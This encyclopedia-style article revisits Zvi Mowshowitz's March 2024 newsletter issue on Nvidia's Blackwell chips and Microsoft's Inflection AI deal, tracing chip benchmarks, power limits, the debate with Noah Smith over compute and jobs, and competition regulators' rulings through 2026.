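# "AI #56: Blackwell That Ends Well": Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Microsoft's hiring of Inflection AI, March 2024 to December 2026

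## What the newsletter reported and argued in March 2024

"AI #56: Blackwell That Ends Well" is an issue of a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI) by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who published it around 21 March 2024. On 18 March Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had announced a new generation called Blackwell. The next day Microsoft hired the leaders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up. Mowshowitz gave short verdicts on both events and used Blackwell in a longer argument about whether people will still have paid work once machines can do all of it better.

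Mowshowitz writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Each numbered issue gathers a week of AI news, quotes other people at length and adds his comments. The series was still running in 2026, when it reached *AI #165*. The notes to *Pick Your Poison*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with him, call his five or more long posts a week "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle". His main worry is that AI systems more capable than people will escape human control and kill everyone. He is also enthusiastic about the everyday uses of current models, and issue 56 shows how he reconciles the two. He was at least 99% confident that models at the level of GPT-4, then a year old, posed no unmanageable threat. His confidence was above 90% but below 99% for models one major leap beyond GPT-4, and at the next leap he began to see existential danger as more probable.

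Most of the issue covers other topics. Elon Musk's xAI had released the weights of its model Grok-1, the learned numbers needed to run it, and Mowshowitz thought the release was harmless in itself but possibly a bad precedent. Western and Chinese scientists had met in Beijing for the second International Dialogue on AI Safety and called for red lines in AI development. A new paper by Joshua Clymer, David Krueger and two colleagues described how a developer could build a "safety case", a reasoned argument to a regulator that its systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replied that nobody knows how to make that argument for a system capable of serious harm.

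### Chips, compute and the companies involved

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but they also suit AI models, which mostly multiply big tables of numbers. "Compute" means the computing power that an AI developer has or uses. Its basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a decimal number. A gigaflop is a billion FLOPs, but people also use the word for a speed of a billion FLOPs per second, an ambiguity that matters below. Developers use compute for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Each request takes more compute, so an AI that took over people's jobs would use inference compute for every hour it worked.

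In March 2024 Nvidia's GPUs were the main hardware for both purposes. The current generation was Hopper, and its best-known chip was the H100. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Inflection was much smaller, with about 70 employees and a chatbot named Pi. Mustafa Suleyman, who had earlier co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft board member. Investors including Microsoft and Nvidia had put $1.3 billion into Inflection in 2023.

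### The verdicts on Blackwell and Inflection

The issue contains six judgements that later events can test:

- Nvidia stated that Blackwell chips, clustered into large modules, would be 25 times as power-efficient as their predecessors. If that was true, Mowshowitz wrote, "so much for electrical power being a key limiting factor."
- The Inflection deal resembled an acquisition without regulatory approval. Here Mowshowitz passed on, without objection, the view of the venture capitalist Tony Wang.
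- The money of Inflection's investors was mostly gone, because Microsoft had to pay only for the people it hired.
- Microsoft would happily have taken Inflection's stock of chips but did not need it.
- Microsoft's share price hardly moved, and investors were reasonable not to see the deal as important.
- The deal "rhymes" with what Microsoft had said it would do to OpenAI. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and to the staff who wanted to follow him. He was back at OpenAI within days.

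The judgement on power does not account for growth in the number of calculations. Better efficiency lowers the electricity each calculation needs, but total consumption falls only if the number of calculations grows by a smaller factor than efficiency does.

Others shared Mowshowitz's view of the Inflection deal. Charlie Guo (2024), in *AI Roundup 059*, called it an acquisition in all but name, and Runtime's *Blackwell launches Nvidia's arena rock era* suggested that Microsoft had arranged it that way to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Mowshowitz's remark about the investors was less well supported. He named Suleyman and Hoffman as the people Microsoft was paying for, whereas Guo lists Suleyman and Simonyan as the heads of the new Microsoft division. He also did not mention a report that Microsoft would pay Inflection $650 million, which may have come too late for him. It appears three days later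 in the contents of a podcast episode, Last Week in AI's *Nvidia's new GPU, Microsoft pays for Inflection AI, Grok-1 open sourced* (2024). Microsoft was worth about $3 trillion, so a deal with a start-up of 70 people could hardly have moved its share price.

### Would scarce compute keep people in work?

Four days before the issue came out, the economist Noah Smith (2024) argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at everything. His reason was comparative advantage, the principle that a producer does best to specialise in what it does well relative to its own other options. A fast-typing investor still hires a slower typist because typing would take time away from his deal-making. Smith argued that this works only because the investor's hours are limited, and he proposed that limited compute constrains AI in the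 same way.

In his example, a gigaflop of compute can produce $1,000 of value if used for a one-hour doctor's appointment, or $2,000 if used for electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. If there is too little compute to do all the engineering, engineering firms bid the price of a gigaflop up to nearly $2,000. A clinic would then have to pay about $2,000 for AI that produces $1,000 of medical care, so it hires a human doctor instead, even though the AI produces five times as much value per appointment.

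How high does the price have to be? Call the price of the unit of compute *p* and the doctor's fee *w*. The clinic gains 1,000 − *p* from the AI and 200 − *w* from the doctor, so it prefers the doctor only when

*w* < *p* − 800.

At a price of $2,000 she can charge close to the full $200 her work is worth. At $900 she has to accept less than $100. At $800 or below, the clinic would choose the AI even if she worked for nothing.

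Mowshowitz accepted the logic of Smith's example but disputed its price for compute. He wrote that a gigaflop then cost about $0.03. In Smith's example, it sells for some 67,000 times as much, and even the $800 threshold is about 27,000 times as much. Mowshowitz observed that at such prices most people could not afford a phone or a computer.

The size of that gap should be treated with caution, because the two men were probably pricing different things. An H100 does roughly a million gigaflops per second, and analysts put its price at around $25,000, so three cents looks like the cost of buying a gigaflop per second of capacity outright and keeping it for years. An hour's use costs far less, but a gigaflop per second is much too little to run a model that could practise medicine. OpenAI's price for GPT-4, which the issue also gives, is a better yardstick. It is $30 per million tokens (word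 fragments) that the model reads and $60 per million that it writes. An hour's conversation is perhaps 12,000 tokens, and if the model rereads the whole exchange at each of sixty turns, the cost is about $11, roughly a seventieth of the $800 threshold. GPT-4 could not replace a doctor, and a system that could might well have cost more to run. The figures still favour Mowshowitz, but by a margin much smaller than 67,000.

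Smith had anticipated the objection that compute would get cheap. In the full text of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he answers that his argument holds however abundant compute becomes, as long as it has some limit. He reasons that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more of what AI does best, so diverting AI to its less valuable uses means giving up more and more value.

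This shows that compute will always have some price, but not that the price will exceed $800, or the equivalent in a real economy. If compute grows faster than the demand for engineering, the value of one more hour of engineering falls until it is worthwhile to use AI as a doctor too. Later critics made the same objection about wages. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* says that comparative advantage implies some human labour keeps some value, but not how many jobs there will be or what they will pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives the example of horses, which people still keep for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

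Mowshowitz thought a lasting shortage of compute very unlikely. Hardware and algorithms improve every year, and in Smith's scenario highly capable AIs would also be working to improve them, with large profits to be made. Given Blackwell's 25-fold gain in efficiency, he saw little sense in counting on the cost of power to keep compute expensive. This weakens Smith's argument less than it seems to, because Smith had not relied on the cost of power. Smith saw energy as a danger because people and machines both need it, and he conceded that AI's owners might bid up its price until ordinary people could not afford food. He placed his hopes in obstacles specific to chip-making, and cited Rock's law, the rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

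The two positions were closer than the tone of the dispute suggests. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, the blogger Steve Newman published emails from the week after the issue appeared, in which Smith agreed that if AI replaces human skills across the board, people escape poverty only through a natural limit on AI, a limit that governments impose, or a redistribution of wealth. He suggested capping the electricity that data centres may use. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he added a preface saying that he had only ever called the good outcome possible and that readers could take the essay as a case for restricting data centres. The remaining dispute is over how likely such a limit is to arise by itself. Mowshowitz called it "absurd" to treat this as the baseline expectation. When Newman asked whether it would not be profitable, in the long run, to keep investing in ways to turn energy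 into compute, Smith answered that he did not know and that it depended on the technology.

### The wage model of Korinek and Suh

Mowshowitz then turned to a formal treatment of the same problem, Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which the economist Tyler Cowen had suggested might be the best paper on the subject so far. Korinek and Suh define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs to do each one. Workers can do every task, while machines can do only those below a complexity threshold, which rises as automation advances. The economy needs all the tasks, so a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another.

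Wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the stock of capital (machines, including compute) and *L* the number of workers, in units where one unit of capital does one worker's job. Labour stays scarce, and wages stay high, as long as

*K*/*L* > Φ/(1 − Φ).

The paper's simulations begin with 61% of tasks automated. At that level, about 1.6 units of capital per worker are enough to cover the automated tasks, and the simulated economy has 4.6. At 90%, it would need 9. If capital falls short, some workers do automated tasks alongside machines and earn only what a machine earns. With the paper's numbers, the wage starts at about 1.4 and drops to 0.5, which is what a worker could produce with no machines.

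| Scenario in Korinek and Suh | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise, with output growing about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, then a long tail of harder tasks | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

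In the paper's simulations, wages collapse while people still have tasks that no machine can do, and in the fourth scenario such tasks never run out. Smith's reading, in an update to his essay, was more reassuring. He took the paper to mean that wages fall abruptly only at the end, when machines take over the last task.

Mowshowitz complained that Korinek and Suh's paper assumes its conclusion. He said the results are obvious once it supposes that AGI only automates existing tasks one by one in an otherwise normal economy. This criticism is partly fair. Korinek and Suh do account for new kinds of jobs, arguing that these only recombine the same elementary tasks, so a machine that can do all of those tasks can do the new jobs too. But they don't answer Mowshowitz's greatest worry, which is whether people would still control the economy.

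Two extensions in the paper, which he did not discuss, also bear directly on his disagreement with Smith. One treats compute as a special kind of capital that is scarce after a sudden advance in AI. It earns very high returns at first, so investors build more until it earns no more than any other capital. The high price on which Smith's doctor depends is therefore temporary, although the adjustment "may last long", according to the paper. The other extension adds an input that all production needs and nobody can produce more of, such as minerals. Wages then eventually fall even under business as usual, settling at 0.14 with the paper's parameters. A hard physical limit therefore protects workers only if it restricts AI without restricting what people themselves need.

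Mowshowitz used the model to argue for slowing the development or deployment of AI if automation ever went too fast, which he thought was clearly not yet happening. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the highest wage growth would let automation run freely for 14 years and then hold it back. Wages would keep growing, but the economy would eventually produce only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

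## Blackwell from announcement to use, 2024 to 2026

Mowshowitz's remark about electrical power relied only on the 25-fold gain in efficiency that Nvidia had projected for one very large model answering long prompts at high speed. Blackwell later matched that figure in tests of that kind. In most standardised tests, though, each Blackwell GPU did between 1.6 and about 5 times the work of a Hopper GPU and drew more power. By late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive was complaining that the company had chips it could not plug in.

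### How Blackwell gains speed

Nvidia builds each Blackwell GPU from two dies, pieces of silicon about as large as a chip factory's equipment can print. A link that carries 10 terabytes per second joins the dies, so software can treat them as one chip. Together they have 208 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100. *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* (Ryan Smith, 2024) points out that Nvidia kept nearly the same manufacturing process as for Hopper, so the transistors hardly shrank and much of the extra speed comes from using more silicon. *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the B200's speed gain per unit of silicon area at only 14%.

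The gain per watt is larger but still modest. The table compares the chips at equal precision, with numbers stored in 16 bits. A teraFLOP is a trillion FLOPs.

| GPU | TeraFLOP per second | Power in watts | TeraFLOP per second per watt | Gain over H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 700 | 1.41 | – |
| B100, the low-power Blackwell | 1,750 | 700 | 2.50 | 1.8 times |
| B200 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.25 | 1.6 times |
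| Blackwell GPU in the GB200 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 1.5 times |

The fastest version is the least efficient of the three Blackwells, because the last increments of speed cost a disproportionate amount of power.

Blackwell can also gain speed by calculating with 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values. The smallest format that speeds up an H100 has 8 bits. Halving the bits doubles the calculations per second and roughly halves the data the chip fetches from memory. At launch, Ryan Smith wondered how anyone would keep a model accurate with so few values. Nvidia gives each small group of numbers its own scale factor, and reports that accuracy is often within about 1% of the 8-bit result.

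The rack is the third source of speed. In the GB200 NVL72, copper cables and switches connect 72 GPUs, each of which can exchange data with the others at 1.8 terabytes per second, or 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. Hopper GPUs had half that speed, and in practice only the eight GPUs inside one server could use it. Between servers, data travelled over an ordinary data-centre network at about 50 gigabytes per second in each direction.

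This matters for large models because of how they write. A language model produces one token at a time, and for each token the hardware has to read the model's weights from memory. Patel and Nishball work through an example with 1.8 trillion weights, their estimate of GPT-4's size. At 8 bits each, the weights fill 1,831 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes and a B200 holds 192, so the operator has to split the model. Suppose 16 GPUs share it, each reading 8,000 gigabytes per second. If every GPU takes a few of the model's layers and passes its result to the next, only one of them works on a given token at any moment, and a user receives

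8,000 / 1,831 ≈ 4.4 tokens per second.

If all 16 GPUs work on every layer together, they read in parallel, and the user receives

16 × 8,000 / 1,831 ≈ 69.9 tokens per second.

The calculation makes the second arrangement 16 times as fast, but it leaves out the time the GPUs need to exchange intermediate results several times in each layer. On Hopper, this exchange slows sharply once the group spans more than one server. In Patel and Nishball's simulation of the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory, raising the speed from about 6.3 to 6.5 tokens per second per user required more than eight GPUs and reduced total output by 23%. According to The Next Platform, a group of 16 Hopper GPUs running this model spent about 60% of its time on communication.

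A larger group of linked GPUs also suits "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* describes operators spreading the experts over 32 GPUs in the rack, compared with 8 in a B200 server. Each GPU then stores fewer experts, which frees memory for more users' conversations, and each time it reads an expert's weights, it can serve more users at once.

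### The claims of 30 times and 25 times

In its launch announcement, Nvidia (2024) stated that the rack provides up to 30 times the inference performance of the same number of H100s and cuts cost and energy consumption by up to 25 times. The conditions appear in small print in Nvidia's technical note and on Nvidia's product page:

- The model is a mixture of experts with 1.8 trillion parameters.
- Each prompt has 32,768 tokens and each answer 1,024.
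- The first token has to arrive within 5 seconds, and the rest at 20 per second.
- The H100s sit in eight-GPU servers that communicate over InfiniBand, a data-centre network.
- The performance is "projected".

In this comparison, Blackwell used 4-bit numbers and Hopper used 8-bit numbers. The energy claim comes from the same scenario. Producing 30 times the output with 1/25 of the energy per token implies that the Blackwell system draws about 1.2 times as much power per GPU.

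One can split the 30 roughly into its parts. Nvidia's *GTC Wrap-Up*, a summary of the launch keynote, credits a single Blackwell chip with 2.5 times Hopper's speed at 8 bits and 5 times with 4-bit numbers. So

30 ≈ 2.5 (silicon) × 2 (number format) × 6 (networking and the choice of test).

Per watt, silicon and number format together account for a factor of only about 3.

Patel and Nishball's simulation supports this division. With both systems using the same number format, they found a gain of about 18 times over the H200. They also objected to the test itself, because Nvidia's keynote slide had the Hopper system split each layer over 64 GPUs, the worst arrangement for it. The long prompt also handicapped Hopper, since reading a prompt takes a great deal of calculation, and an H200 system can meet the 5-second limit only by serving few users at once. With prompts of 512 tokens and answers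 of about 2,000, the gain fell below 8 times. Still, they did not think the scenario unrealistic, and suggested that AI agents might read even more for each token they write. This suggestion has held up, since coding agents now routinely work through large bodies of code.

For training, Nvidia claimed much less. In the keynote its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared two ways of training the 1.8-trillion-parameter model in 90 days: 8,000 Hopper GPUs drawing 15 megawatts, or 2,000 Blackwell GPUs drawing 4. The energy comes to

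15 MW × 24 hours × 90 days = 32,400 megawatt-hours for Hopper, and

4 MW × 24 hours × 90 days = 8,640 megawatt-hours for Blackwell,

a factor of 3.75. The Next Platform also gives a faster option, 6,000 Blackwell GPUs for 30 days at 12 megawatts, which uses the same 8,640 megawatt-hours. Training gains less than inference because it handles many tokens in parallel. The GPUs therefore spend more of their time calculating and less of it waiting for memory, and Nvidia's training comparison did not use 4-bit numbers. Anyone who applied the 25-fold figure to AI as a whole, as Mowshowitz did, was overlooking this half of the demand for compute.

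### What the tests found

MLPerf is a set of tests in which hardware makers run the same models under the same rules and submit their results. The table shows the gains per GPU over Hopper. GB300 is an improved Blackwell rack, with 1.5 times the 4-bit speed and more memory.

| MLPerf test | Systems | Gain per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation, Stable Diffusion XL | B200 and H200 | 1.6 times |
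| Mixtral 8x7B, a small mixture of experts | B200 and H200 | 2.1 times |
| Llama 2 70B | B200 and H200 | 2.8 to 3 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GB200 and H200 | 3.4 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GB200 and H200 | 3.2 to 4.2 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GB300 and H200 | 4.7 to 5.2 times |
| Training | GB200 and Hopper | 2.6 times |

The first four rows come from Nvidia's account of the April 2025 round, the DeepSeek rows from Nvidia's figures for the following round, and the last row from Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. In the April language-model tests, Blackwell used 4-bit numbers and still met the accuracy requirements.

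Nvidia also advertised a 30-fold gain from the April round, but this figure came from a different comparison. Nvidia's *Speed Demon* compares a 72-GPU rack with an 8-GPU server. The rack has nine times as many GPUs, so a 3.4-fold advantage per GPU becomes about 30-fold overall. The gain is smaller still after accounting for power use. Signal65's *MLPerf Inference v5.0* reports that B200 systems were about three times as fast as H200 systems but used 30% more power, making them about 2.3 times as efficient.

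Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) reported much larger gains from a different kind of test in *InferenceX v2*. They ran DeepSeek's R1 model, a large mixture of experts, on close to 1,000 GPUs and measured total output at a range of response speeds, using the best current software for Hopper. At 75 tokens per second per user, a GPU in the GB200 rack produced up to 55 times as much as an H100. For GB300, the gain reached 65 times with the same number format and 100 times with 4-bit numbers on Blackwell only. They concluded that Huang had promised too little in 2024. Even if each Blackwell GPU draws 1.7 times the power of an H100, a 55-fold gain in output means over 30 times as many tokens per unit of energy.

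The same rack performed 3.4 times as well as Hopper in one test and 55 times as well in another because the tests required different speeds. The MLPerf test on Llama 3.1 405B allowed 175 milliseconds per token, or less than 6 tokens per second. At that pace Hopper can serve many users together, so each read of the weights serves all of them. At 75 tokens per second it can serve very few, so its output per GPU falls sharply and the ratio rises. According to a summary on SemiWiki, *InferenceX v2* reports 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar, depending on speed.

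The benchmark also shows how much of the gain comes from the rack, because GB200 racks and B200 servers contain nearly the same GPU. At 60 tokens per second per user, a GPU in the rack produced almost three times as much as one in a server. At 130, the rack had almost no advantage, because the few users a system can serve at that speed need no more than eight GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* shows a similar pattern for a newer model. At 47 tokens per second, a million tokens cost $0.35 on B200 servers and $0.11 on a GB300 rack. At 67, they cost $0.45 on the servers and $0.35 on the rack.

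Nvidia lent SemiAnalysis some of the hardware, and its engineers helped tune the software. AMD's engineers did the same for their own chips, and the code is public, so Nvidia's help is a weak reason to dismiss the results. The results confirm Nvidia's "up to" claim for large models running at high speeds. The MLPerf results are a better guide for someone with a smaller model or users who can wait longer.

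### Delay, prices and the successor

Nvidia had promised the first products for late 2024 (Crouse, 2024, *NVIDIA GTC Keynote*). In August 2024, news outlets reported that a design flaw would delay them by three months or more. The flaw lowered the yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. Nvidia fixed it by changing a mask, one of the templates for printing the chip, and Huang later took the blame on the company's behalf. Some systems reached customers before the end of the year, and volume shipments began in the quarter to January 2025. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* that the packaging process that joins the two dies also had a "shaky start", but they thought its yields had stabilised by March 2025.

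The racks took time to become dependable. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on them. The copper connections between the GPUs still failed too often, even after long testing, and operators lacked good tools to find the faults. So for about a year and a half after the announcement, Blackwell did little to help train the largest models. Nvidia later reported that the main cloud providers had deployed the GB200 rack at scale.

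Early price estimates were close to what buyers later paid. Huang estimated $30,000 to $40,000 per GPU the day after the launch, and analysts expected a full rack to cost around $3 million. By August 2025, according to Patel and Nishball, a large cloud company paid $3.1 million for a rack, or about $43,000 per GPU including its share of processors, switches and cables. Networking and storage brought the total to $3.9 million. An H100 server with eight GPUs cost about $190,000, or $24,000 per GPU. Including running costs, a GB200 GPU cost 1.6 times as much to own as an H100, so it had to be at least 1.6 times as fast to be worth buying.

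Rubin, the next generation, was at the engineering-sample stage in July 2026. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, measured one Rubin rack running DeepSeek R1, and Nvidia promoted the result as a 10-fold gain in output per megawatt over GB200. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) showed in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that this figure used Blackwell results from 2025, before a year of software improvements. Compared with GB300 running current software, Rubin produced about twice as much per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user and about four times as much at 200.

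### Power became a tighter limit

Mowshowitz's expectation about power proved wrong. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, some 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected the amount to more than double by 2030. Late in 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that he now lacked sites with power rather than chips, and that chips could end up sitting in inventory because he could not plug them in. Nvidia now writes that "power is the ultimate constraint". *NVIDIA touts Blackwell's AI efficiency gains in racks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how the company advertises its racks by how much a data centre can produce within a fixed power budget.

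The keynote's figures show why more efficient chips did not reduce demand for power. A company using 15 megawatts to run 8,000 Hopper GPUs for a 90-day training run could do the same work in the same time with 2,000 Blackwell GPUs, freeing 11 megawatts. Or it could use all 15 megawatts to run 7,500 Blackwell GPUs and finish in 24 days. As long as more compute brings in more money or produces a better model, the company will choose the second option and then look for another site. Its power consumption depends on how many chips it can buy and house, and each Blackwell chip draws more power than a Hopper chip.

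Patel, Xie and Nishball expected inference to follow Jevons' paradox, in which people use so much more of a resource when it becomes cheaper that total consumption rises. They cited Nvidia's estimate that a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, needs 20 times as many tokens and 150 times as much compute as an ordinary one. Even with the full 25-fold gain, a reasoning model's answer would take six times as much electricity as an ordinary answer did on Hopper.

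Efficiency still helped, because without it the same work would have needed far more power, or more likely nobody would have done most of it. Mowshowitz was also right about the price of electricity, the point at issue in his argument with Noah Smith. Ibarra and colleagues put the full cost of owning a GB200 GPU at $1.84 per hour in 2026. At the keynote's 2 kilowatts per GPU and an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity accounts for about 16 cents of that, so doubling its price would raise the cost of compute by only about 9%. The shortage was instead of grid connections and finished buildings to go with them, which take years to get at almost any price.

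A shortage of that kind affects what customers pay more than what owners spend. The $1.84 figure is an owner's cost, as are the corresponding $2.36 for GB300 and $3.57 for Rubin. Rental prices also include the owner's margin, and companies that already have GPUs running can charge more when sites with power are scarce.

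## The Inflection deal, the regulators and the deals that followed

Competition authorities in the UK, the EU and Germany each concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection amounted to a merger. None blocked it, and only the British authority examined whether it harmed competition. Large technology companies have since made at least six more hire-and-license deals, the largest costing $20 billion. In these deals, a company hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the start-up.

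### What Microsoft paid for

The fullest account of the terms is the decision of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). The deal had five parts:

- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees, and almost all of them moved. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist.
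- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, which left Inflection free to use it and to license it to others.
- Inflection and its shareholders waived any legal claims over the hiring, also for a payment.
- Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.
- Some of the staff who had moved would give Inflection technical support for a transition period.

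The CMA redacted the payment amounts. According to the American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver, and Inflection used the money to pay off its investors.

Inflection's investors still had something to sell, although Mowshowitz had judged that they had lost most of their money. They could sue over the hiring, and their company owned the methods that its engineers would go on using at Microsoft. Microsoft told the CMA that it took the licence so that the new staff could use their know-how without the risk of litigation, and it made the job offers only once it had the waiver. The $650 million is half of what Inflection raised in 2023, so repaying that round in full would also have taken unspent cash. Getting half back is still much better than losing most of it, but the investors gave up the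 prospect of a large gain on a company valued at $4 billion less than a year earlier.

Microsoft told the CMA that it chose not to buy Inflection because a purchase would have brought no material synergies. It said it had already built its own chatbot, Copilot, and did not want a second one, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent" but also pointed to other motives, which the CMA removed from the published text.

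### How hiring a team became a merger

The CMA can review a deal only if it finds a "relevant merger situation". Two "enterprises" must have come under common ownership or control, and the deal must meet one of two size tests. The CMA must also decide within four months of the deal's completion. It extended that limit here, partly because the companies had failed to comply with its demands for information.

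UK law defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", so it need not be a company, but it must be more than "bare assets", such as machines or individually recruited workers. In a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance, the Supreme Court explained that a buyer acquires an enterprise if it gets more than it could have got by buying equipment and hiring people separately on the open market, and the extra value comes from those assets having already worked together.

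Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. Inflection's employees had resigned one by one and accepted individual offers that did not depend on how many others accepted, while some people stayed or went elsewhere. Inflection still owned Pi and its models and could sell them to anyone. Microsoft also said that Inflection's consumer and business products were inseparable, and that it had not continued the combined business because the new staff worked on Copilot.

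The CMA replied that the team is the core of an AI business, because models go out of date so quickly that the rights to an existing one are worth little without people who can build the next. By hiring nearly all of Inflection's team at once, Microsoft got a group that had established projects, shared know-how and habits of working together, and that could continue Inflection's plans for consumer AI straight away. The CMA considered this enough to count as an enterprise, even without the licence. Microsoft had also gained access to Inflection's computing clusters, but the CMA's conclusion did not depend on them.

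I find the CMA's case the stronger one, and the technical-support agreement is a good reason to think so.

 
Inflection needed help from its former engineers to keep operating, which suggests that the know-how had left with them.

### Counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's

Inflection's UK turnover was too small to meet the first size test. The second, the share-of-supply test, requires that the two enterprises together supply at least 25% of some good or service in the UK and that the deal increases their share. The CMA has wide discretion over which service to consider and how to measure it. It chose chatbots and measured shares by visits to their websites in February 2024.

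Among the 14 chatbots in the data, Copilot and Pi each had between 0 and 5% of UK visits, so together they were far below the 25% threshold. ChatGPT had between 60 and 70%. The CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's, so the combined share was also between 60 and 70%, and Pi added the small increase that the test requires. The data left out apps and smaller chatbots, but the missing chatbots would have needed 1.4 times as many visits as all 14 in the sample to bring a 60% share down to 25%.

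The CMA justified counting ChatGPT by saying that Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, had enabled Microsoft to "materially influence" OpenAI's policy. The CMA had not yet decided whether it could review the partnership between the two companies, it added. In March 2025 it decided that it could not, as the case page for its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) records.

The two decisions are compatible, though they look contradictory. Material influence is the lowest level of control that UK merger law recognises, and in 2024 it was enough for the CMA to add ChatGPT's share to Microsoft's. But the CMA could review the partnership only if control had changed recently, and Microsoft's influence dated from 2019, long past the four-month limit. Only a later move to a higher level of control could have allowed a review, and the CMA did not find one.

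### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA judged the deal's effect on competition against what would have happened without it. Nobody proposed a baseline other than the situation before March 2024, so the CMA assumed that Inflection would have remained an independent competitor. It then asked whether losing that competitor could substantially reduce competition in consumer chatbots or in foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks.

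Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots by UK visits, well behind the ninth. Its traffic barely grew between January and April 2024, while many rivals' traffic rose markedly. Inflection's models did about as well as competitors' on common benchmarks, and the company promoted Pi's emotional intelligence as what set it apart. But most rivals knew little about Inflection, and several said other chatbots had similar abilities. Microsoft regularly tracked other competitors in its internal documents but seldom mentioned Inflection.

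Inflection's plan to supply models to businesses was at an early stage. One potential customer saw nothing that made it stand out, and another thought OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could offer similar qualities. The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 without an in-depth investigation.

The CMA treated the team as the most valuable part of the business when it established its right to review the deal. That is in some tension with its later finding that the team had no strong capacity for innovation compared with its competitors. Both can be true, since a team may be essential to its own company and still be one of many good teams. But the evidence about Pi's users was much firmer than any evidence about what the team might have built in five years.

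### The EU, Germany and the United States

The European Commission (2024) also called the deal a "concentration", its term for a merger. In its view, Microsoft had obtained everything needed to take over Inflection's position in chatbots and foundation models, while Inflection had announced that it would move to a different business. Inflection's revenue was too low for the deal to require notification in the EU. The Commission therefore invited member states to refer the deal to it under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which allows such referrals for smaller deals, and seven did.

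On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an unrelated deal, the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test developer Grail. Wilson Sonsini's *Summary of Key Developments* (2024) explains that the Commission had been accepting referrals from national authorities that had no power to review the deals themselves, and the court held that it could not do this. All seven states that had asked the Commission to review the Inflection deal withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the matter without a decision. According to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024), critics had called the Commission's use of these powers overreach, while the Commission argued that it needed them against "killer acquisitions", in which large companies buy start-ups to shut them down.

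The Dutch authority, ACM, was unhappy with this outcome. In *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, it described Inflection as an innovative newcomer whose user base had grown substantially in a short time. The CMA's traffic figures for early 2024 do not support that description, at least for the UK, but ACM never got to investigate.

Germany's merger law has a threshold based on price, meant for valuable companies with little revenue. The country's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) that the Inflection deal was a de facto takeover worth more than €400 million, enough to meet that threshold. But the law also requires the target to have substantial operations in Germany, and Pi had too few German users to meet this requirement. The authority's president,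 Andreas Mundt, said it could review similar deals in future and prohibit them if necessary.

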